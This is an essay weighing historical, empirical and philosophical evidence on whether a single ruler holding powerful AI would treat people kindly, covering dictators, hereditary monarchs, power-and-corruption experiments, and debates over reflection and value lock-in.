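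Norway has treated its people better than either country, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 for each of them. But Norwegians already had a stable democracy when they found oil, so no single person could decide to keep the money.

### Did Stalin and the Kims become worse as they became safer?

One commenter under Habryka's post claimed that dictators such as Stalin and the Kims became stranger and much more brutal once the checks on their power disappeared. If this is generally true, rulers become worse when their hold on power is secure.

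Stalin's record fits this only partly. After defeating his main rivals by 1929, he forced peasants onto collective farms, which led to a famine in 1932 and 1933 that killed more than five million people. Police records list about 680,000 executions during the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938. Strong rivals might have prevented some of this. But the killing did not keep rising with his power. He was even more powerful after the Second World War, yet the same records list fewer than 10,000 political executions from 1946 to 1953, though about 2.5 million people were still in camps and labour colonies in the early 1950s.

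Historians disagree about Stalin's motives for the Terror. Robert Conquest thought he wanted absolute personal power. Oleg Khlevniuk, who worked in the Soviet archives, argues that Stalin expected a war and wanted to eliminate possible traitors beforehand. James Harris thinks that poor intelligence and forced confessions convinced Stalin that he was surrounded by plots. If Khlevniuk or Harris is right, Stalin killed out of fear when hardly anyone could threaten him. For other people to be safe from a sole ruler, he would therefore have to feel safe as well as be safe. His AI could truthfully tell him that nobody was plotting against him, but a man like Stalin might still believe that everybody would plot if given the chance.

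Another commenter doubted that a ruler could shed such fears at all. The commenter argued that Stalin's paranoia was what protected him from a coup, so he couldn't drop it once he had won. The commenter also suspected that a ruler who suddenly had no plots to watch for might find the freedom disorienting or even painful.

The claim about the Kims is stronger. When members of rival factions criticised Kim Il-sung in 1956, he expelled them, and a delegation from Moscow and Beijing made him take them back. Within a few years, he had purged them anyway. According to the historian Andrei Lankov, North Korea became much more repressive than the Soviet Union over this period. The government began to classify everyone by their family's political background, which affected where they could live, study and work. After Kim Jong-il took over from his father in 1994, he had a palace rebuilt as his father's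 mausoleum while the country slid into a famine that killed at least several hundred thousand people. But the Kims have never been fully secure. They face a hostile and much richer South Korea, they depend on Chinese trade, and Kim Jong-un had his uncle executed in 2013.

In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita tested a related idea with data on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. A new leader's supporters know that he may soon replace them, so he has to reward them well to keep them loyal. Over time, he gets rid of those he dislikes or distrusts. Fidel Castro, for example, had replaced six of his first 21 ministers by the end of his second year in power. The supporters who remain expect to stay, so they need smaller rewards to remain loyal and are more willing to suppress an uprising. The leader can then spend less on them and on the public.

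The data support this, but the changes are small. Between a leader's first and tenth years, the overall measure of what the government provides falls by about 13 percent of a standard deviation, and freedom of assembly falls by about 20 percent. By comparison, moving from a fairly small winning coalition to a fairly large one raises the overall measure by about one standard deviation and freedom of assembly by 1.2 standard deviations. Torture becomes more common the longer leaders stay, but a separate index of political terror shows no clear change. When Melnick and colleagues compared leaders only with themselves at different times, only the results for assembly and torture remained statistically significant.

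So rulers don't usually become kinder as their position gets safer, at least at the levels of safety real leaders reach. But the average leader in the data lasted only about four years, and even the longest-serving dictators had to worry about coups.

### Kings who inherited their power

Hereditary rulers seem a fairer test, because they didn't have to betray or kill anyone to reach the throne. One participant in the 2026 exchange looked at some who had lived fairly free of pressure and thought that about half had ruled well, while the others had fallen under the influence of the nobles around them and neglected the commoners. The participant did not list these rulers or define ruling well. Someone else pointed out that a king has a motive to spread the story that he is just and his advisers are to blame.

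Few kings were free of pressure, either. In *Killing Kings* (2011), the criminologist Manuel Eisner examined the fates of 1,513 European monarchs between 600 and 1800. About 22 percent died violently, most of them by murder. Kings also needed peasants to pay taxes and fight, so looking after them was partly in the king's interest.

In *History's Masters*, Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer compared the ability of European monarchs with the fortunes of their states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. States did better under able monarchs, but only where parliaments were too weak to restrain them. To check that ability was the cause, Ottinger and Voigtländer relied on the tendency of monarchs with closely related parents to be less able. In *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* (2017), Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol studied leaders from 1874 to 2004. Where leaders faced few constraints,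 economies grew faster under hereditary ones, perhaps because these leaders wanted to pass on a healthy country to their children.

These studies can't confirm that half of hereditary rulers were good, because they measure success rather than kindness, and a king who conquered his neighbour improved his state's record. But the studies do suggest that when one person has few constraints, the result depends heavily on who that person is. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken similarly found in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) that when leaders died in office of illness or accident, their deaths made the most difference to economic growth in autocracies. In Oman, Qaboos and his father both had oil money, but only Qaboos built schools on any scale.

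### When help is free

No ruler has ever been completely secure or able to help everyone while sacrificing almost nothing. Leopold would have had to give up his profits, and Stalin could not both export grain and feed it to the people who had grown it. History therefore can't show how a ruler with both advantages would act.

The closest cases may be those in which outsiders offered to help. In the late 1960s, the World Health Organization began a campaign against smallpox in Mobutu's Congo. Mobutu let it proceed, and the country had its last case in 1971. But after Cyclone Nargis left about 138,000 people dead or missing in Myanmar in 2008, the country's generals kept most foreign relief workers out for about three weeks, apparently because they feared foreign interference.

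A ruler with no enemies would have had no such reason to refuse, so this comparison fits Habryka's argument. But in both countries, other people proposed the help and did the work, and the ruler only had to allow it. A sole ruler's AI could make similar offers, if he wanted an AI that made them.

### The intelligence curse

Even rulers who care nothing for their people have usually needed some of them to be healthy and educated. Suppose schooling a child costs the state $100,000 and raises the taxes she will pay over her life by $300,000. A finance minister who doesn't care about children will still build schools. But if an AI can do the child's future job more cheaply, schooling her brings in no extra tax, and he has no financial reason to pay for it.

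The Intelligence Curse is named after the incentives that would follow if AI replaced most labour. Governments would get their money from companies that own or use AI, much as oil states get theirs from oil. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. People without wages would lose much of their power to make demands, because they could no longer strike or take their skills elsewhere. The paper suggests that power could then depend entirely on land, capital, resources and control over AI.

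Oil has never freed rulers from needing people as fully as machines could. It can run out, so oil states have a reason to develop other industries, and they still need human soldiers and officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the most abhorrent systems of the past relied on people, which left people with some influence, and that these systems eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic human needs. A state run by machines could survive no matter how many of its people went hungry.

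In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay prosperous through investments or government payments but lose their influence over the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities and might not survive.

These arguments mostly concern companies and governments that compete with each other. The Intelligence Curse warns that a state which taxes its AI companies to support everyone could fall behind states that don't. A sole ruler would have no competitors, so he could feed everyone without that risk. Having no practical reason to help people also wouldn't give him a reason to harm them. He would give them more or less depending on how much he cared about them, and The Intelligence Curse allows that people might live on charity from the powerful.

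But people would start to lose bargaining power long before anyone became sole ruler. As AI took over the work of soldiers and officials, a leader who wanted absolute power would need fewer people to cooperate and would have less reason to win their support with public services. Qaboos relied on roads and clinics as well as troops to end the rebellion in Dhofar, but with enough cheap armed drones he might not have needed the clinics.

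## Are people who reach great power worse than average, and does power change them?

Cruel or callous people may be better than others at becoming sole ruler, or more eager to try. If so, surveys of ordinary people understate the danger. Power might also make people worse once they have it. Historians can't easily separate the two effects, because a brutal president may have been brutal all along or may have become so in office. Careful screening could help keep cruel people from winning power, but someone who passed every test could still turn out badly if power makes people cruel.

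### What it takes to win

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka accepts that evil people are more common among autocrats than elsewhere. But he argues that most of the selection must be for competence, and he guesses that Putin is at around the 90th percentile for evil. He also thinks that much "brokenness" in people's minds would hinder them in such competitive positions, so someone with an overwhelming urge to hurt people would probably fail on the way up.

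Habryka measures selection in bits, and each bit halves the number of candidates. Selecting one person from Russia's population of about 144 million takes about 27 bits. Narrowing the field to the worst tenth of the population takes only 3.3 bits, which leaves nearly 24 for competence, ambition and luck, so Habryka's two claims are compatible. But narrowing it to the worst thousandth takes only ten bits and leaves 17 for everything else, so the winner could be a monster even if competence accounts for most of the selection.

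Some of Habryka's critics think the climb to power favours bad people. One argued that ambitious people often have to choose between hurting someone and losing a chance to rise. Suppose two colonels want to command the army, and either could remove a rival by having him arrested on a false charge. Only one of them can bring himself to do it. After a few more choices like this, he is a general while the other is still a colonel.

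Another commenter objected to treating competence and evil as separate qualities. In a struggle for power, a competent person is one who can stop rivals from combining against him, partly by being quick to suspect people and quick to strike. This is a good description of how someone survives in a politburo, but it fits the founder of an AI company less well, because founders also have to attract investors and engineers who could easily work elsewhere.

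Kind people may also be less likely to want power. One commenter pointed out that anyone with a lot of power will end up hurting people, or at least failing to help people they could have helped. Many people find this frightening, but it won't deter someone who enjoys being in charge and doesn't mind hurting others. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2019 study by Houston in which people who scored higher on psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism or sadism were more motivated to gain power.

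These arguments are stronger for callousness than for cruelty. The second colonel gains from being willing to have a rival arrested, but not from enjoying it. A forum commenter compared this to baseball, where players have to run to get on base, but people who love running don't necessarily make the best players, because running takes time away from learning to hit. A colonel who has people arrested for fun makes enemies he didn't need. Other officers hear about it and avoid allying with him, and he may put more into crushing one rival than the victory is worth.

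Someone else replied that a person who enjoys an opponent's defeat has more to gain from winning and so will try harder. That could decide a single fight, but a long career requires many allies, so over time the waste and bad reputation probably matter more. If so, the people who reach the top are more likely to be callous than sadistic. That would be fairly good news for everyone else, because callous rulers are less dangerous than sadistic ones once they have everything they want.

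### Executives, candidates and strongmen

Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely than others to become leaders, and slightly less effective as leaders. The link between these tendencies and becoming a leader was weak among men and almost absent among women. Newspapers have reported that one chief executive in five is a psychopath, but Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there is "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

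Even the weak link may not come from a lack of concern for others. Researchers who study psychopathy at work usually look at boldness, impulsiveness and meanness, and a bold person can be kind. In a summary of their work for the public, Landay and Harms suggest that leaders may do best with a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies, because boldness helps them make difficult decisions. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another analysis of many earlier studies, similarly found that extraversion could explain why narcissists are more likely than others to become leaders.

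Some evidence also supports the claim that nastiness makes it harder to gain power. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples with nearly 44,000 people and found that those who scored higher on Machiavellianism or psychopathy tended to do their jobs worse. But bad work doesn't always prevent promotion. *What is malevolence?* describes a 2010 study by Paul Babiak and colleagues, in which managers with psychopathic traits got poor reviews from their subordinates but sometimes high ones from their bosses, who presumably had more influence over promotions. About 4 percent of the 203 managers scored at least 30 on Hare's checklist, which is several times the rate among ordinary adults but amounts to only eight people.

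A weak correlation between psychopathy and success among ordinary managers can matter much more at the very top. Suppose that psychopathy and success in gaining power both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, which psychologists would call weak. About 3 percent of the most successful one in a million people would then come from the most psychopathic 1 percent of the population. If the correlation were 0.2, about 9 percent would. These figures assume that the same pattern holds at the extremes, which it may not, since a moderate amount of boldness seems to help leaders more than a large amount. Still, even if few executives are psychopaths, the rate could be much higher among people with a chance of ruling the world.

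Politicians are a closer comparison than managers, but the evidence about them is mixed. *What is malevolence?* reports that candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point measure of dark traits. But in Denmark, politicians scored higher than voters on a trait that combines honesty and humility. In both countries, the researchers relied on politicians' descriptions of themselves, which politicians are practised at giving.

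Researchers usually have to rely on other people's ratings to assess autocrats' personalities. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) used ratings of 157 candidates in 81 elections by more than 1,800 scholars. Nai and Toros classed 14 of the candidates as autocrats, including Putin, Trump, Erdoğan and Duterte. On a scale from 0 to 4, the autocrats averaged 3.05 for psychopathy and the other candidates 2.15. The gap was smaller between the autocrats and other right-wing candidates, who averaged 2.55.

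These ratings are weak evidence about anyone's private character. About six scholars rated each candidate, answering two questions about each dark trait, and most had probably never met the person. The scholars leaned slightly to the left on average, while all 14 autocrats were on the right. The ratings are also circular, because a scholar who knew that Duterte talked openly about extrajudicial killings would naturally call him callous, and that kind of talk is also why people call him a strongman. If he had ordered the killings only to win votes, the rating would have been the same. And when seven Belgian political experts filled in a personality questionnaire about Trump, they disagreed about most of his traits.

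All 14 had also won power through elections, so the ratings provide no evidence about people like Kim Jong-un or Xi Jinping, who never faced a competitive election. *Nuclear psychopathy?* (2025) uses expert ratings to estimate the psychopathic traits of Cold War leaders and describes the role of such traits in international politics as underexamined.

### From one percent to nine

If cruel people are more likely than others to gain power, the chance of a cruel ruler depends on both how common they are and how much more likely they are to gain it. Suppose 10,000 people enter a lottery to become sole ruler, and 100 of them, or 1 percent, would rule cruelly. If each of those 100 gets ten tickets and everyone else gets one, the cruel people hold 1,000 of the 10,900 tickets, so the chance that one of them wins is about 9 percent.

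In general, if a share *p* of people would be cruel rulers and each of them is *k* times as likely as anyone else to gain sole power, the chance of a cruel ruler is

kp / (kp + 1 − p).

| Share of people who would be cruel rulers | Equally likely to gain power | 3 times as likely | 10 times as likely | 30 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
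| 5% | 5% | 14% | 34% | 61% |

One commenter guessed that about 1 percent of people have more sadism than empathy, but thought the risk would rise to about 10 percent, almost the same figure as the lottery, because psychopaths tend to seek and find power. That implies such people are about 11 times as likely as others to reach the top. Habryka's estimate of a 3 percent chance that Putin has an active taste for torture would follow from the same 1 percent if they were only about three times as likely. So the optimist and the more worried commenter could agree completely about how common such people are and disagree only about how much more likely they are to gain power.

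The figures for managers and the bell-curve calculation suggest that psychopaths might be three to nine times as likely as others to reach high positions. Ten is therefore a fairly pessimistic guess for cruelty, which probably helps a career less than callousness does. But the right number depends on how someone would become sole ruler. *What is malevolence?* warns that some places, such as North Korea, may select so strongly for bad traits that it hardly matters how common those traits are in the population. If cruel people were a thousand times as likely to win, a cruel ruler would be 91 percent likely even if only 1 percent of people were cruel. The same post cites work suggesting that revolutions favour ambitious and ruthless people who like taking risks. Someone who gained control of a powerful AI in a coup would therefore be more worrying than someone who happened to be running the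 right company at the right time.

### Giving people power at random

To find out what power does to people, researchers have to assign it at random, so that those who get it start out no worse than those who don't. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) did this with 478 business students in Switzerland, 162 of whom were made leaders. Each leader decided how to divide points, worth real money, with followers who had no say.

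In the simplest version, a leader had one follower. By default, the leader got 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points, which took 60 away from the follower. Bendahan and colleagues gave some leaders more power by adding two followers. They gave others a fourth option, which was worth an extra 150 points to the leader but took away 180. Some leaders got both. The researchers estimated how likely each kind of leader was to take points at their followers' expense:

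| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The most powerful leaders were therefore twice as likely to behave badly as the least powerful ones. But power wasn't the only thing that changed. The followers' total loss stayed in the same proportion to the leader's gain, so when there were three followers, they shared it and each lost less. Some leaders may have felt they weren't hurting anyone very much. The fourth option was also a bigger temptation. A student who refuses to take 50 points from someone but agrees to take 150 hasn't necessarily become a worse person, because perhaps the first offer was just too small to tempt them.

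In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked students what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 percent said the leader should choose the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the results. Then 168 of the students became leaders and made 15 decisions each. Partway through, some got more followers and later a more selfish option. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone. Students who had scored well on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

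Mead (2018) and her colleagues tested whether power changes how people see themselves. They told 206 people that they had achieved the best score in a leadership test, then made half of them bosses in a group task, with control over their subordinates' rewards. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports that power made bosses with high testosterone feel more entitled and more willing to exploit others. The researchers measured testosterone but did not change it, so it may partly be a sign of something else about these people.

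An older experiment hints that power also changes how people see their subordinates. In 1972, the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 students manage workers in a simulated company. Half of the managers could change the workers' pay, transfer them or fire them. The workers were fictitious and every manager received the same output, but the managers with these powers thought less of the work and were less interested in meeting the workers. The experiment was very small, but if the same thing happens on a larger scale, a ruler might come to believe that his subjects deserve little, and so not feel unkind when he gives them little.

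### Does power reduce empathy?

The best-known studies of power and empathy are less reliable than you might expect from their fame. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to write about a time they had power over someone, and others about a time someone had power over them. Everyone then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Those who had written about having power were nearly three times as likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing things from others' point of view.

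But only 57 people took part. In *Many Labs 3* (2016), Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated another of the Galinsky team's experiments on the same idea with far more people, at about twenty universities, and could not reproduce the result. In other experiments, Marianne Schmid Mast and colleagues (2009) found the opposite: giving people power made them better at reading others' feelings.

Gerben van Kleef and colleagues (2008) had pairs of strangers tell each other about painful experiences. People who generally felt powerful responded with less compassion. This is closer to what matters for a sole ruler, who could understand that people are suffering and not care. But the researchers measured how powerful people already felt rather than assigning power at random, so unsympathetic people may simply be more likely to feel powerful.

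Writing about power is also different from having it. Bendahan and colleagues criticise experiments that ask people to write about power because participants may guess what the researchers want and have little or nothing at stake. The leaders in their own study controlled real money, which makes their results more convincing. The better experiments show that giving people power can make them greedier, but nobody has reliably shown that it makes them care less about suffering.

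### Corrupted or revealed

When a person behaves worse after gaining power, power may have corrupted them, so that they want worse things than before, or it may have revealed what they already wanted but couldn't have. A head teacher who starts shouting at junior staff a month after her promotion may have started to see them as beneath her, or she may have wanted to shout for years and kept quiet because she needed their support. Randomly assigning power can't settle which explanation is right, because it can show that power caused the shouting but not how.

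If power brings out traits people already have, rather than pushing everyone in the same direction, it should make kind people more generous and selfish people more selfish. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues tested this in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). They measured participants' moral identity, meaning how important it is to them to be caring, fair and honest. Then some participants wrote about having power and others about an ordinary day. Each participant could take up to ten points from a shared pool to improve their chances in a lottery, but if the group took too much, nobody would get anything.

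After writing about an ordinary day, people took about 6.5 points regardless of their moral identity. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took more, about 7.5, and those with a strong one took less, about 5.5. Serena Chen and colleagues found much the same in 2001, when they seated some students in a professor's chair to make them feel powerful. The students then chose which exercises to do themselves and which to leave for another participant. Those who usually paid attention to other people's needs took on more of the work when they sat in the professor's chair, while those who thought of relationships more as exchanges took on less.

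These experiments share the weakness of the empathy studies, because writing an essay or sitting in a chair gives nobody real control over others. The differences are also small. In Bendahan and colleagues' experiment, power made even the honest leaders more corrupt, which is evidence against the idea that power only reveals what people are already like. Perhaps those leaders were only somewhat honest, and it took a larger temptation to show it. But Mead's bosses also became more entitled, which looks more like a change in the person than a loss of restraint.

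The evidence somewhat favours the view that power reveals character rather than changing it, at least over the hour or so that an experiment lasts. Most leaders behaved worse when they had more to gain or when each victim lost less, which could happen without any change in what they wanted. This makes it more useful to know what a candidate for great power is already like. But a clean record is only modestly reassuring, because many people have never had the chance to do something very bad and get away with it.

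People under a sole ruler may have more to fear from cruelty than from the greed seen in these experiments. A student who takes 60 points from a follower wants the money, which a sole ruler would not need. None of the experiments tested whether power made leaders more willing to hurt people for no profit. If power did turn some decent people cruel, it would add to the risk from selection. For example, if it did this to one in twenty of the decent people who reached the top, the 9 percent chance in the lottery would rise to about 14 percent.

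A real ruler would also have far longer than an hour to change. One commenter under Habryka's post suggested that much of what is wrong with the world comes from people who start doing harsh things because they have to and end up valuing harshness for its own sake. A general who has spent thirty years ruining rivals may be proud of his ruthlessness and defend it long after he has no rivals left. Habryka doubts that such values would last if the general thought about them carefully. He expects people to get bored with old habits, to imagine how their lives could have gone differently, and to try not to let accidents of their past determine what they care about.

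## Would reflection make a cruel or selfish ruler kinder?

Reflection is the process of learning, reasoning and self-change that turns a person's present values into idealized ones. Whether it would soften a ruthless general depends on where his ruthlessness comes from. Optimists think that most hatred grows out of false beliefs, fear and scarcity. A powerful AI could help remove all three.

When plague reached western Europe in 1348, people in many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and killed thousands of them. A ruler who had blamed his Jewish subjects and then learned that a bacterium caused the plague would have no reason left to punish them. Cruelty that comes from fear may fade too. One commenter under Habryka's post traced much malice to people who don't feel safe, feel smaller whenever a rival does well, or keep others dependent on them because they dread being left. Such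 people might calm down if they were safe for long enough. Villages that fight over a river can also stop if each gets all the water it wants.

Some hatreds outlast the beliefs that first justified them, though. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2012) found that in German towns whose people had massacred Jews during the plague, attacks on Jews were more likely in the 1920s, almost 600 years later, and the Nazis won more votes. By then hardly anyone believed that Jews had poisoned the wells, but people had found new things to blame them for, such as Germany's defeat in the First World War. An AI could refute the new story too, but a ruler who wants a reason to hate someone may look for another. Abundance also has limits. David Althaus, who writes about the risk of extreme suffering in the future, agrees that status contests, which one person can win only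 if another loses, could become more common as scarcity recedes.

Habryka's hopes for reflection in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* don't depend on wisdom leading every mind to the same values. He thinks most animals and most AI systems would end up with values very far from ours if they grew wiser and had everything they needed, and he allows that even humans might diverge radically. He says he is not arguing from moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks or wants. If moral realism were true, a ruler who grew wiser might discover that cruelty is wrong, but Habryka doesn't expect that kind of discovery.

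More narrowly, Habryka doubts that the traits of a dictator or a swindler make someone so bad at reflecting that their idealized values would be worse than those of a random non-human mammal or a current chatbot left to itself. A dictator starts with human friendships, human tastes and a human sense of beauty, and a chatbot may not. Habryka also expects that hardly anyone with an intact mind would choose to keep false beliefs about important things, because people know how useful true beliefs are.

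### A Caligula who makes no mistakes

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor who, according to ancient writers, had prisoners tortured in front of him while he dined. This imaginary ruler knows all the facts, reasons perfectly and has no conflicting wishes. He has nothing to fear and plenty of everything, yet he wants other people to suffer as much as possible. If he could exist, reflection alone doesn't guarantee kindness, because he has already done all the reflecting there is to do. Sharon Street, another philosopher, later discussed him at length.

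Philosophers who follow David Hume think a ruler could reflect fully and still be cruel. Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that people can use reason to work out what is true and how to get what they want, but not what to want in the first place. He thought a desire is unreasonable only if it depends on a false belief or if the person has chosen the wrong means to satisfy it. If Caligula has a slave flogged because he thinks the slave stole a ring, someone can show him that the ring fell behind a couch. But if he does it because he likes the screaming, he has made no mistake for anyone to correct. Hume even wrote that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not being unreasonable.

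Kantian philosophers think Caligula does make a mistake. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that people should act only on principles they could will everybody to follow. Korsgaard (1992) gave a modern version of the argument in *The Sources of Normativity*. A person can step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a good reason to act. To answer, she needs some idea of who she is, for example a mother, a soldier or a citizen. She could give up any of these roles, but she needs some role, because as a human being she needs reasons. So if she treats anything as a reason, she is already valuing her own humanity.

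Korsgaard then argues that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so one person's humanity gives reasons to everybody. If a man is tormenting a stranger and the stranger asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?", the man can't help hearing a reason to stop rather than mere noise, even if he carries on. *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism* (Cummiskey, 2011), which discusses a later book of hers, describes the view she defends as "the rational necessity of morality".

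Gibbard used his Caligula to challenge Korsgaard. Even if Caligula must value his own humanity, he doesn't seem to contradict himself by caring nothing for anyone else's. He understands the stranger's question and enjoys it. R. M. Hare had found a related difficulty in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), which describes a Nazi so sincere that he would want to be killed if he turned out to be Jewish. The Nazi's principle is monstrous, but he is willing to apply it to everyone. Gibbard's *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (2007) describes moral thinking as a way of planning how to live. On a view like that, people who condemn Caligula are planning against him, and they don't need to show that he has made an error.

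If Korsgaard is right, and a person's idealized values are what they would want after correcting every error, then even Caligula's idealized values would be decent. But the actual Caligula might not act on them. His AI could prove to him that he was being inconsistent, and he could go on abusing prisoners anyway, since Korsgaard accepts that the man tormenting the stranger is able to continue. Similarly, if moral realism is true, a ruler could learn that cruelty is wrong and still be cruel. So even on the more hopeful philosophical views, reflection would protect people only if their ruler wanted to do what he had reason to do.

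A Humean can still be fairly optimistic about real rulers. Street accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people, but she argues that such characters, once we imagine them in enough detail, have very little in common with human beings. The historical Caligula was devoted to his sister Drusilla, and had the Senate declare her a goddess when she died. He also wanted people to admire him. Wishes like these can conflict with cruelty, so reflecting on them could give him reasons to be less cruel. Hume doubted that anyone is malicious for no reason. In his second *Enquiry* (1751), he asked whether a man out walking would as willingly tread on a stranger's gouty toes as on the pavement, and he suggested that even the emperor Nero's cruelty might have come from constant fear and resentment. Habryka's view of Putin is similar.

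### The facts first, or control over his own mind?

The reply to Habryka from May 2026 raises a different problem. Suppose Hitler gains perfect knowledge and complete control over his own mind, but not at the same moment. Whether he ends up decent or monstrous depends on which comes first. If he gains the knowledge first, he learns from economics and psychology that other things caused the troubles he had blamed on Jews. He is embarrassed, and gives up his antisemitism. If he gains the control first, he realizes that his values might drift as he learns, perhaps towards those of the people he hates, so he makes his Nazi ideals permanent before he learns anything more.

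One commenter objected that order should not matter to somebody who reasons properly. This is true of beliefs. Take the ruler who blames a minority for a famine that his own farm policy caused, and suppose he puts the odds that they are guilty at 4 to 1. The rainfall records turn out to be ten times as likely if his policy was to blame, and the grain ledgers, independently, five times as likely. He should divide his odds by ten and by five, which gives

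4 ÷ 10 ÷ 5 = 0.08,

or about 12 to 1 that they are innocent. He gets the same answer if he reads the ledgers first, because it makes no difference which number he divides by first.

Unlike the order of the evidence, the timing of an edit to his own mind does matter. If he makes himself unable to doubt their guilt before he reads anything, his odds stay at 4 to 1 whatever he reads later. If he waits until he has read both sets of records, he no longer believes they did it, so he has no belief to protect.

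Desires may depend on order even without deliberate editing. A commenter in the same discussion compared values to a taste for beer. Most people dislike their first beer. Those who give up don't feel they are missing anything, while those who persist come to enjoy beer and are glad they did. If kindness and cruelty are acquired tastes like this, a ruler could arrive at either one and see no reason to change. A more hopeful commenter thought that tastes which bring people nothing of real value, such as an addict's taste for heroin, tend to fade once people look honestly at what they are getting. That may be so, but a cruel ruler would change this way only after finding cruelty disappointing, and some torturers apparently don't.

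### Would he really lock in his hatred?

Lock-in means that a ruler fixes his values so that they can never change. Several people in the discussion doubted that anyone sensible would do this. One argued that it makes no sense to lock in a hatred that only follows from a mistaken belief. If Hitler hated Jews because he thought they were conspiring against Germany, then his goal was to keep Germany safe, and he should have been glad to learn that there was no conspiracy.

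But a man like Hitler would have to know that his hatred depended on a belief that might be wrong. People who believe in a conspiracy often take arguments against it as part of the conspiracy, so he might protect his hatred because he expected somebody to try to talk him out of it. The real Hitler tried something like lock-in with the means he had. On 29 April 1945, the day before he killed himself, he dictated a political testament telling his successors to uphold the race laws and keep fighting the Jews without mercy. His country was in ruins by then, and one might have expected failure on that scale to make him wonder whether he was wrong.

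Another objection is that a ruler with a superintelligent adviser would at least ask its opinion before permanently altering himself. He already trusts it to carry out his orders, and people often seek advice about permanent changes. This is a strong objection, because asking would give him the facts before he made the change. If the AI tells him, "You want this because you think they caused the famine, and they didn't," he may drop the idea.

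The advice will depend on his question, though. If he asks how to make sure he never betrays the dead of his own people, an obedient AI may tell him how. He may also have a reason not to ask. A commenter under Habryka's post imagined a ruler who hates a man named Bob so much that he would never think Bob had suffered enough. Habryka thought this sounded like a compulsion few people would endorse on reflection. The commenter agreed that some would be glad to be rid of the hatred, but said others would correctly foresee that Bob would suffer less if they let it go, and would arrange their reflection so that they never did.

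People also have good reasons to want some protection from their future selves. One participant would tell an AI to reset his mind to its present state if he ever began filling the universe with torture chambers. Another suggested trying out each change temporarily, then returning to the old self, who would read a record of the trial and decide whether to make the change permanent. A short trial can catch sudden mistakes, but it takes a long one to notice slow drift, in which a person accepts many small changes and becomes somebody he would once have detested. These precautions could preserve a kind ruler's values or a fanatic's, and both rulers might describe them in the same words.

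A ruler who locks in his hatred is at odds with the person he might become. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't mind any pain that will come on a future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), in discussing Street's work, explains that if the man's preferences change at midnight, his Monday and Tuesday selves are effectively at war. On Monday he may happily book an agonizing operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he regrets it. The man can at least object on Tuesday, but once the ruler has locked in his hatred, the later self who would have regretted it never exists.

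### Do spread and muddle solve the problem?

Yudkowsky's paper on extrapolated volition already allowed that a person could develop in several ways, which he called spread, and that a person's wishes could contradict each other, which he called muddle. If the spread concerns what kind of person someone wants to be, it could affect millions of his later decisions.

A commenter on the May reply argued that spread solves the problem of Hitler. An AI of the kind Yudkowsky described would consider every possible order of events and see that some lead to a decent Hitler and others to a monstrous one. Where the results disagreed, it would not act. Yudkowsky wrote that when spread and muddle are too high, a young AI of this kind "does not guess". It leaves the question open and calls a programmer, or shuts itself down safely. Under the paper's proposal, it is also easier for a distant future self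 to stop something than to start it. For example, if a person's unimaginably wise future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand, that is a good reason not to destroy cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill the world with them.

Under these rules, the AI might cure Hitler's tremor, since every version of him would presumably want that, and leave the Jews alone, since the decent versions would object to hurting them. This protection would be real, but it would come from the AI's caution rather than from any good in Hitler. As the same commenter noted, the paper doesn't settle how much weight each possible version should get, and a version that appears in one case out of a thousand can hardly have a veto over everything.

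More importantly, a sole ruler's AI is unlikely to work this way. An obedient AI carries out what the ruler intends now, and if it consulted anyone about a hard case, it would consult him. Variation in the outcomes of reflection is also a problem for Habryka's claim. If Hitler would become kind when reflecting in some orders and cruel in others, nobody can say what his idealized values are, only what they might be. The same could be true of Putin.

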